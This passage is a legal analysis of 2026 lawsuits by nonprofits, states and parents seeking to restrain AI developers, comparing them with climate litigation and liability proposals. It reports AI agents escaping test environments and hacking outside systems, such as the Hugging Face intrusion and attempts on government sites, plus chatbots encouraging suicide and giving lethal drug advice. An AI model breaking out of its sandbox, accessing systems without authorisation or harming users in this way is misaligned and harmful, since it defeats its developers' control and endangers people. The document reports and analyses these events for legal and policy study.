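Hacking is the easiest of these to connect to existing law, because unauthorised access to computers is generally a crime, though such laws may be hard to apply to an AI agent that nobody told to break in. But a judge who found that the companies had allowed illegal hacking could order them to prevent it without halting AI development as a whole.

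The groups argue that the practices that would justify a freeze are a public nuisance, under the old rule against conduct that endangers a community's health or obstructs the use of property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of doing both, the second by interfering with computer systems. In California, a private person who sues directly for public nuisance must normally show a special injury that the rest of the public has not suffered. The groups present the nuisance as unfair competition, perhaps to avoid that requirement.

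Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits have gathered substantial evidence of real problems with control, but will find it much harder to show that the law lets a judge suspend an entire category of technology. He also objects that they equate incomplete understanding of AI models with an inability to control them. Regulators allow aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly, as long as someone can manage the risks. The comparison is fair, but it partly supports the nonprofits, since aircraft and medicines need official approval before sale.

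### Diverted resources: an injury in California

According to ABC News, the nonprofits allege that they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the harms that each company's models could cause. They do not claim that an AI system has hacked them. The alleged diversion of resources may be enough for a California state court, but it would probably fail in a federal one.

California once allowed something close to an *actio popularis* against businesses. Anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, whether or not the company had harmed them. In 2004 voters ended this by passing Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to show an injury in fact and a loss of money or property that the unfair practice caused.

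The California Supreme Court explained how an organisation can meet this test in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The insurer Aetna had a policy that discouraged doctors in its network from referring patients to providers outside it. The association, which represents doctors, estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members how to respond. The justices held unanimously that staff time diverted in this way can be a loss of money or property. Three conditions apply:

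- The organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute.
- It must have spent the resources in response to a practice that threatened that mission.
- The spending must be independent of the lawsuit and of preparations for it.

The third condition stops a group from creating its own injury by hiring lawyers. The first two may be harder for some plaintiffs to meet than for others. Dangerous AI plainly threatens the mission of a group founded to make AI safer, but the companies can argue that responding to it was already the group's planned work. A sudden need to deal with escaped AI agents would more clearly divert a group that protects children online from its planned work, but the connection to its mission would be less obvious.

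The group must also have spent the hours responding to practices that already threatened its work. It could easily have spent them on chatbots or hacking incidents, but it would find it harder to show that it had already lost money because of a superintelligent system that nobody had yet built. If so, the nonprofits would get standing through smaller, present problems, as the Carolina neighbours did through warm lake water in *Duke Power*.

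### Why the same hours fail in federal court

The US Supreme Court took a much stricter view in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations that opposed abortion challenged the agency's decisions to relax the rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The associations said they had spent money on studies, petitions and public education, diverting resources from their other priorities. The Court unanimously held that an organisation with no other injury "cannot spend its way into standing". Otherwise, almost any campaign group could challenge almost any policy by spending a little money opposing it.

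The justices had to distinguish their own decision in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which involved a fair housing group that ran a counselling service for people looking for homes. When a Black woman who worked for the group asked which flats were available, a landlord's staff lied to her. The Supreme Court later explained that the lies had directly interfered with the group's existing service, whereas the medical associations had only chosen to respond to a policy they disliked.

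The nonprofits' claim, as reported, looks more like the medical associations' claim than the one in *Havens*. A case in which an AI agent broke into a charity's computers and stopped it from advising clients would be closer to *Havens*, but the charity would then hardly need to argue that it had diverted resources.

The California rule is easier to defend than it first appears, because the California court was interpreting a statute that voters had written, while the federal justices were enforcing a constitutional limit on their own power. A small organisation is also harmed when it loses a week of a counsellor's work, whoever decided how to use that time. The federal objection is still serious, because the California test relies heavily on an organisation's own account of its plans and why they changed.

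The companies cannot easily defeat the nonprofits by moving the suit to federal court, because a federal judge who found that the groups lacked federal standing would normally send the case back to state court. Bot Mutiny reported the day after the filing that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

Several AI users want the opposite result and have sued Google, Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI, alleging that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to slow development together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The allegation is unproven, but a customer who paid too much or received a worse product would have an ordinary economic injury, which is far easier to plead than a shared risk of extinction.

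### Florida's suit and its request to stop new models

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June, accusing the company and Altman of deceptive and unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The office alleged that ChatGPT, a consumer product, had already harmed people by helping mass shooters, encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves and collecting data from children without parental oversight.

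OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported in July. Florida had prepared for this by stating in its complaint that it made no federal claims and cited federal laws only as evidence of public policy. By 10 September the judge had sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

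On 28 September Florida asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, wanted the court to bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. He also wanted it to keep minors off ChatGPT and limit how the chatbot imitates a person and prolongs conversations. The motion cites the Hugging Face intrusion, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's entry into an Australian health department site.

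Uthmeier also relied on a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of bad behaviour by AI models. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, point out that most of the incidents investigated by then had caused no known real-world harm. The incidents are better evidence of weak control than of injury to Floridians.

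Florida relied on the industry's warnings, as the nonprofits later did. It called the motion a rare case in which the defendants had publicly endorsed the order sought against them. OpenAI answered that it wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That is a political position, but it resembles the argument that helped defeat Hunt. Florida's judge may have to consider whether restraining one developer would protect anyone.

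By then, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only with more safeguards and better alignment, according to Walker and Lotz. Florida can argue that a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company wishes, while OpenAI can argue that it acted responsibly without being ordered to. The motion was still pending on 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Eight more states in October

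On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They alleged that the company had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and had misled people about its safety. They said ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users, including parental controls.

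Some of the states made demands that go well beyond chatbot safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that these include limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) mentions restrictions on testing advanced models and fines of up to $50,000 per violation.

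Judges normally shape an order to fit the violation they have found. If OpenAI lied to parents about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to stop lying and to change the product, but the lie does not obviously justify an order controlling research on future models. The states could strengthen their case for such an order by proving that OpenAI also misled the public about its ability to control those models.

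Such suits can succeed through settlement. BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to stronger child safety measures in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026. A company may accept conditions in a settlement that a judge would hesitate to impose, though giving up self-improving models would be a bigger concession for OpenAI than parental controls are.

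### Why a state needs no individual victim

A state that enforces its own law does not need to identify a resident who could have sued. Florida's consumer protection statute lets the attorney general seek a court order against anyone who has violated it, is violating it or is likely to do so. Attorney General Uthmeier's office only had to decide that the case served the public interest. But damages compensate for actual losses, so a state that claims them for its residents must show that at least one of them suffered a loss.

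States have also long been able to sue to end a public nuisance because they are responsible for the health and safety of their populations, as Georgia did against the Tennessee copper company. State courts do not apply Article III's standing rules, so the Florida judge does not have to ask whether an injury is "certainly impending".

The attorneys general nevertheless talk mostly about victims. Brenna Bird of Iowa explained that state law lets her act "on behalf of the whole group of Iowans who have been hurt" (Opsahl 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Mike Hilgers of Nebraska said he wanted a Nebraska jury to decide what harm his state had suffered. Stories about children are likely to persuade jurors and voters, whatever the statute requires.

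Even when a state can sue without a victim, it must still prove a deceptive or unfair practice, or a nuisance, and no court had yet held that developing a very capable AI model is any of these. Kris Kobach of Kansas said that it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had introduced more than 150 bills, most of which had not reached a committee vote. A judge could see the same figures as a reason to wait, because elected politicians are still deciding what the rules should be.

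### Parents who have lost a child

The people with the clearest injuries are suing over what ChatGPT told a user. Private plaintiffs had filed dozens of suits against OpenAI by October 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's petition cites one in which parents allege that the chatbot encouraged their child to commit suicide. In another, parents allege that it told their teenage son he could safely combine drugs that then killed him.

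These parents clearly have a personal stake. OpenAI can dispute causation, for example by arguing that a user was already ill or had ignored warnings, and it can deny that its product was defective. If the parents win, a court can award damages without deciding anything about the future of AI. These cases are close to ordinary product liability cases, and they do not share the *Hunt* plaintiff's difficulty of alleging harms that "could" or "may" occur.

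But the claims are also poorly suited to preventing an AI catastrophe. A chatbot that gives a teenager lethal advice has not escaped anyone's control the way the agents in July did. The remedy for one problem may do nothing about the other, since better age checks, for example, would not keep an experimental model inside its testing environment.

A plaintiff who wants an injunction in federal court must show a sufficient likelihood of future injury, as the judge told Hunt. A past injury, however severe, is not enough by itself. A father whose son has died can obtain compensation for the death, but to stop OpenAI from training its next model, he would have to show that the model is likely to harm him.

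## What the climate cases imply for legal strategy on AI catastrophe

Like the climate claimants, a father who wants to stop the next AI model has to prove something about the future, but he has much less evidence.

### What claimants can show a judge

Climate claimants could rely on measured emissions, harm already under way, scientific assessments that governments accepted, and a numerical target. *Litigating the Climate Emergency* notes that the Dutch Supreme Court and the German Constitutional Court both extensively cited the UN climate panel's assessments and the Paris Agreement's goals. People who fear an AI catastrophe can point to security incidents and the developers' own warnings, but there is no agreed probability of such a catastrophe, and no official body has said how capable a model can safely become.

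The gaps affect each of the five questions about standing differently:

| Question | Climate claimants | AI claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Has harm occurred? | Floods, heat deaths and lost coastline, with more forecast | Break-ins and dangerous advice, but no catastrophe and no agreed probability |
| Is it the claimant's own? | Some people are more exposed because of age, health or location | Extinction would threaten everyone alike |
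| Did the defendant cause it? | A known share of emissions | A short list of developers, but no way to know whose model would do it |
| Can a court relieve it? | Every tonne avoided reduces the damage | Other developers may continue, and nobody knows the safe level |
| Is it the court's business? | Governments had often endorsed targets | Governments have not agreed on a limit |

The lack of a probability for AI catastrophe matters most to whether harm has occurred or is close enough, while the lack of a safe level matters more to whether a court can help and should try. In *Urgenda*, the 25% figure let judges order a minimum emissions cut without designing a policy.

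Estimates of the danger vary widely. Bliss (2024) reports in *Existential Advocacy* that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 1 in 10, while another philosopher, William MacAskill, thinks the chance from all causes combined is probably below 1%. Ord's figure for climate change is only 1 in 1,000, but heatwaves and floods were enough for climate claimants, who never had to prove that humanity might die out.

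The estimates are large enough for a court to take seriously. In the methyl bromide case, the D.C. Circuit accepted a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 129,000 per person. Even if Ord's figure of 1 in 10 were 10,000 times too high, the risk would still be 1 in 100,000. But the government and the pesticide industry had each calculated the cancer risk, with results that differed by less than a factor of two. Ord's figure is an informed personal judgment, and he concedes that such estimates are highly speculative.

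The developers' warnings partly fill this gap, because a company's admission against its own interest is usually persuasive. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, doubts that the warnings are against the companies' interest. He argues that executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms. A defendant could hardly argue in court that its own warnings were a distraction, but a judge might still discount an executive's interviews. Kayser-Bril's theory fits open letters better than OpenAI's decision to pause training of its most capable models, which had an obvious downside for the company.

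### One demand in four courts

Suppose an association with a few thousand members wants a developer to stop training models stronger than its current best, or wants a government to make the developer stop.

In a US federal court, the claim would probably fail because the harm is not imminent enough. The association needs one member who faces an imminent injury. But the next training run could kill that member only if the developer built a stronger model, the model acted against its developer's intentions, the safeguards failed, and the model was able to kill people on a large scale. *Clapper* rejected a similar chain of guesses. The association could argue that a "substantial risk" is enough, but it would then face the same problem as Tamlyn Hunt in Hawaii, which is that other developers could carry on. An order against the federal government could cover every American developer, but *Lujan*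 makes it harder to sue over a failure to regulate someone else, and the government would cite *Juliana* against any order that set national technology policy.

A California court might hear the case if the association had already diverted staff time to deal with the developer's practices. The claim would still probably fail on the merits, because the association would need a law that makes it unlawful or unfair to train a stronger model. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic harm from advanced models in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care over safeguards. The defendant could object that a freeze goes much further than the bill Newsom vetoed.

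A Dutch foundation could sue the state on behalf of current residents without identifying a particular victim, and the Dutch Supreme Court has held that a risk can be immediate even if the harm is decades away and may never happen. The foundation would still have to prove that the risk from AI is real, whereas the state conceded the climate risk in *Urgenda*. It would also have to specify the Netherlands' part in preventing a catastrophe. None of the companies that the American nonprofits sued in November is Dutch, so a ban on AI training in the Netherlands would achieve little. The country has more influence through ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, but a demand to restrict ASML's exports would require a different lawsuit.

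The foundation could try suing a developer instead, if the Dutch courts had jurisdiction over it. Chatham House points out that human rights arguments in *Urgenda* helped define a duty of care under Dutch tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In 2021 a court in The Hague used similar reasoning against the oil company Shell and ordered it to cut emissions by 45%. An appeal court lifted that order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to help limit climate change but could not derive a percentage for a single company. Judges setting a maximum capability for an AI model would have even less guidance.

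The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints only against states, and only after the claimants have tried their national courts. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would be an obvious state to sue. Individual members would need convincing evidence that a catastrophe would probably affect them, and even Ord's estimate of the risk is far too low to show that. The association's claim would also fail unless the court extended an exception it has so far limited to climate change.

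### Using a present injury to reach the larger risk

In *Duke Power*, neighbours who feared a nuclear accident established standing because of warm lake water. A company hacked by an AI agent or a family harmed by a chatbot could likewise establish standing. The best argument for this approach is that the judge would have proven facts to consider and the defendant could not call the danger imaginary.

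The main obstacle is the remedy, which normally has to fit the injury. The claimant should therefore choose an injury whose cause could also lead to catastrophe. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, a court could order a developer to prove that its test environments are isolated before it tests an agent's hacking ability. This would protect other companies from break-ins and reduce the risk of losing control of a stronger system. The order would demand much less than a freeze, and a judge could check compliance without deciding how intelligent a model may be.

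In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes using damages to link present victims' claims to catastrophic risk. Ordinary damages compensate victims for their losses, so they cannot deter a developer from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. They also fail as a deterrent when the loss would bankrupt the company. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he understands that insurance policies are currently limited to about $10 billion.

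Weil would have courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been far worse. The award would reflect the risk the developer took when it trained or released the system. He gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is:

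(1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) + (8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 100 + 8,000 = 8,100

US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes the expected harm $81 billion. Courts would divide this sum among the smaller accidents that someone can sue over. If they expected ten such accidents, each would carry about $8.1 billion in punitive damages.

The amount depends heavily on the chance of extinction. If the jury put that chance at 1 in 100 million, the expected deaths would fall to 180 and the total to $1.8 billion. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. He thinks rough awards would still encourage caution, as long as juries do not consistently guess too high or too low. The lack of an agreed probability would therefore make the award unpredictable, but it would not prevent the victim from suing.

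Another advantage of Weil's approach over a freeze is that nobody has to tell the court what a safe model looks like. The developer, which knows the most about its own systems, would have to decide whether to release a model now or wait for better safety methods.

Current American law does not allow most of this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits them in proportion to the victim's own loss, normally to less than ten times that loss, so an intrusion that cost a company $5 million would probably lead to a punitive award below $50 million. Weil also wants strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if the victim could not prove carelessness. By February 2026 he was recommending compulsory insurance as well, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

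Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, acknowledges several ways the scheme could fail:

- A catastrophe might come without any smaller accident first.
- The causal chain might be too long, for example if one company published information that helped its rivals catch up and made everyone less careful.
- Developers might move to countries with weaker rules.
- Governments are often immune from suit, and their officials respond more to politics than to money.

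Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes larger awards when the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Under that test, a break-in by an escaped AI agent should lead to a larger award than bad medical advice from a chatbot.

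### Associations, officials and new statutes

The best argument for letting associations sue is that an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, so individuals may never be able to show that they are especially exposed. The main obstacle depends on the court. In U.S. federal court, an association still needs an injured member, while at the European Court of Human Rights it would have to rely on the exception for climate cases.

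That exception does not currently cover AI, since the court confined it to climate change in the case about toxic waste near Naples. However, an AI catastrophe would also be a common concern of humankind. The residents near Naples could bring their own complaints, but if no individual could qualify as a victim of AI risk, the case for admitting an association would be stronger. Even Judge Eicke was willing to consider an exception for climate change on the ground that no individual could qualify.

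The Strasbourg judges, however, could support the climate exception by citing the Aarhus Convention and national laws that let environmental groups sue. No similar treaty covers AI safety. The court might extend the exception to AI, but it is unlikely to do so before a national court has examined the evidence of the danger.

Public officials can sue without identifying a victim. A state attorney general can also demand documents, and a company's internal safety tests might supply some of the evidence that private claimants lack. Access to those documents may be as valuable as any court order. The main obstacle is that officials can enforce only existing laws, which mostly cover deception, unfair practices and nuisance. Elected officials may also prefer a quick settlement about child safety to a long dispute over future models.

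A statute could solve more of these problems at once. Congress or a state legislature could give people a right to demand a safety assessment before a developer trains a stronger model, and could define the threshold that the courts lack. *Massachusetts v. EPA* shows how much a procedural right can help in federal court, though *Lujan* still requires the person suing to have a concrete injury. A state legislature could go further in its own courts.

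Such a law would be hard to pass, and a badly drafted one could make matters worse, because judges sometimes decide that a regulatory scheme replaces ordinary tort claims. Weil told AXRP that any new AI law should therefore state expressly that it leaves those claims intact.

### What 53 interviews found

Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, studied lawyers and other advocates who work on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He interviewed 53 people over three years and spent five months observing the Legal Priorities Project, a non-profit that students and a visiting professor founded at Harvard Law School in 2020. He sat in on 59 of its online meetings.

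The group chose its causes by asking how many people a problem affected, how much attention others already gave it and whether lawyers could do anything about it. At first its members thought AI was important but hard to influence, so they worked on engineered pandemics. They moved towards AI as new legal and political opportunities appeared.

During the study, the Legal Priorities Project created a litigation team with a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer. The team later shifted towards advising on legislation and regulation. The shift suggests that people with strong reasons to sue saw better opportunities elsewhere, though it does not prove that lawsuits would have failed.

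Some of those interviewed worried that judges look to precedent and have little training in probability. Others hoped that courts would treat future generations as a political minority in need of protection. The advocates also foresaw conflicts between a client's interests and the cause. For example, a hacked company may want a quick payment, while its lawyer wants a ruling that restrains the whole industry. An internal report warned against repeating civil rights cases in which lawyers had overridden their clients' interests. A lawyer who represents only future people, by contrast, has clients who cannot object to anything.

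These AI lawyers also distrusted emotional appeals, fearing they would lead their movement to focus on smaller and more immediate dangers. The climate plaintiffs, by contrast, put children and grandmothers at the centre of their cases. The judgments give the AI lawyers some support, since rulings against governments usually depended on targets and missing plans. But a case without a sympathetic claimant may not attract enough public backing to lead to legislation.

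Bliss became a regular participant in the group's discussions and says his good relationship with its members probably influenced some of his interpretations. He also conducted his interviews before the 2026 incidents, which may have changed what lawyers think they can prove.

### Precaution and the human rights debate

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though nobody agrees on how likely extinction is. They regard the precautionary principle, set out in the Rio Declaration, as a general principle of law that applies beyond environmental issues.

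They then apply the principle to the right to life. A human rights treaty does not bind private AI companies, but a state has a positive obligation to protect people from them. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the right to life to a natural disaster, so the danger need not come from a human being, and a state could not excuse itself by saying that an AI system had acted on its own. The harm could also occur abroad, because in the Inter-American Court's view a state can be responsible for significant damage that activities on its territory cause to people in other countries.

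The best evidence for this argument came later. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice accepted that a state must take plausible signs of environmental danger seriously and must do more when the potential harm is worse. That test is far easier to meet than "certainly impending". The main obstacle is that the court was describing a duty to protect the environment. A claimant would have to persuade judges to apply the same reasoning to AI, and then find a court with jurisdiction over the United States or China.

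Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them. They admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach. A weaker version of the precautionary principle only permits states to regulate under uncertainty. It would help a government defend an AI law against a trade complaint, but it would not help anyone force a reluctant government to act.

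Critics answer that AI's benefits are certain while the existential danger is speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of precaution, supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. Sunstein's position is a good reason to spend money on safety, but it less clearly justifies a halt, because he also wants governments to choose the least costly way of reducing a risk.

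The idea of using human rights law in this way predates the first AI lawsuits. In *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks*, Ramiro (2022) asked readers of an online forum whether the climate cases offered a model. One objection is that human rights lose their force if they cover every serious problem. Another is that opponents of ordinary building projects would delay them by invoking a right not to die from AI. Some large human rights organisations once raised the first objection to climate claims, but the courts accepted several of those claims anyway. The second objection is a reason to require a coherent account of the danger, as the German Constitutional Court did in the particle collider case.

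### Early defeats and a short deadline

A weak lawsuit can damage stronger ones that follow. The ruling against Hunt came from a trial judge and does not bind other courts, but a loss on appeal would be more serious. Several leading AI developers are based in California, where federal trial judges must follow the Ninth Circuit's strict approach to causation in *Genesis B*. A state appeal court could do even more harm by ruling that developing a powerful model can never be a public nuisance, since that would also restrict the state's attorney general.

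The Legal Priorities Project's internal papers point out that even a defeat can educate the public and attract supporters. That may be true of a case that reaches trial, where experts give evidence, but a quick dismissal for lack of standing teaches the public very little about AI. Careful lawyers also cannot prevent other people from filing first, as Hunt did.

The slowness of litigation is a more serious problem. *Urgenda* took six years, the Swiss women's case more than seven and *Juliana* almost ten, though the Norwegian dispute over three oil fields took only about three and a half. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. A lawsuit filed in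 December 2026 that moved as fast as *Urgenda* would finish around the end of 2032.

The forecast could be wrong. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as the group now estimates, and the group calls its analysis of the error highly preliminary. A case that would be too late in 2027 could still be useful if progress slowed. New statutes and treaties also take years, so the deadline is no reason to prefer them to lawsuits.

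A claimant can sometimes obtain an enforceable order before the final judgment. Urgenda won its first order in less than two years, and the Bonaire order took effect while the government appealed. Florida has requested a temporary injunction, which a judge can grant within weeks, but usually only if the claimant shows at the start that the case is likely to succeed. A claimant seeking to halt all stronger models would have to persuade a judge of the danger before either side has had time to test the evidence. A request to secure a particular test environment needs much less proof, and after the Hugging Face intrusion most of the facts are already public.
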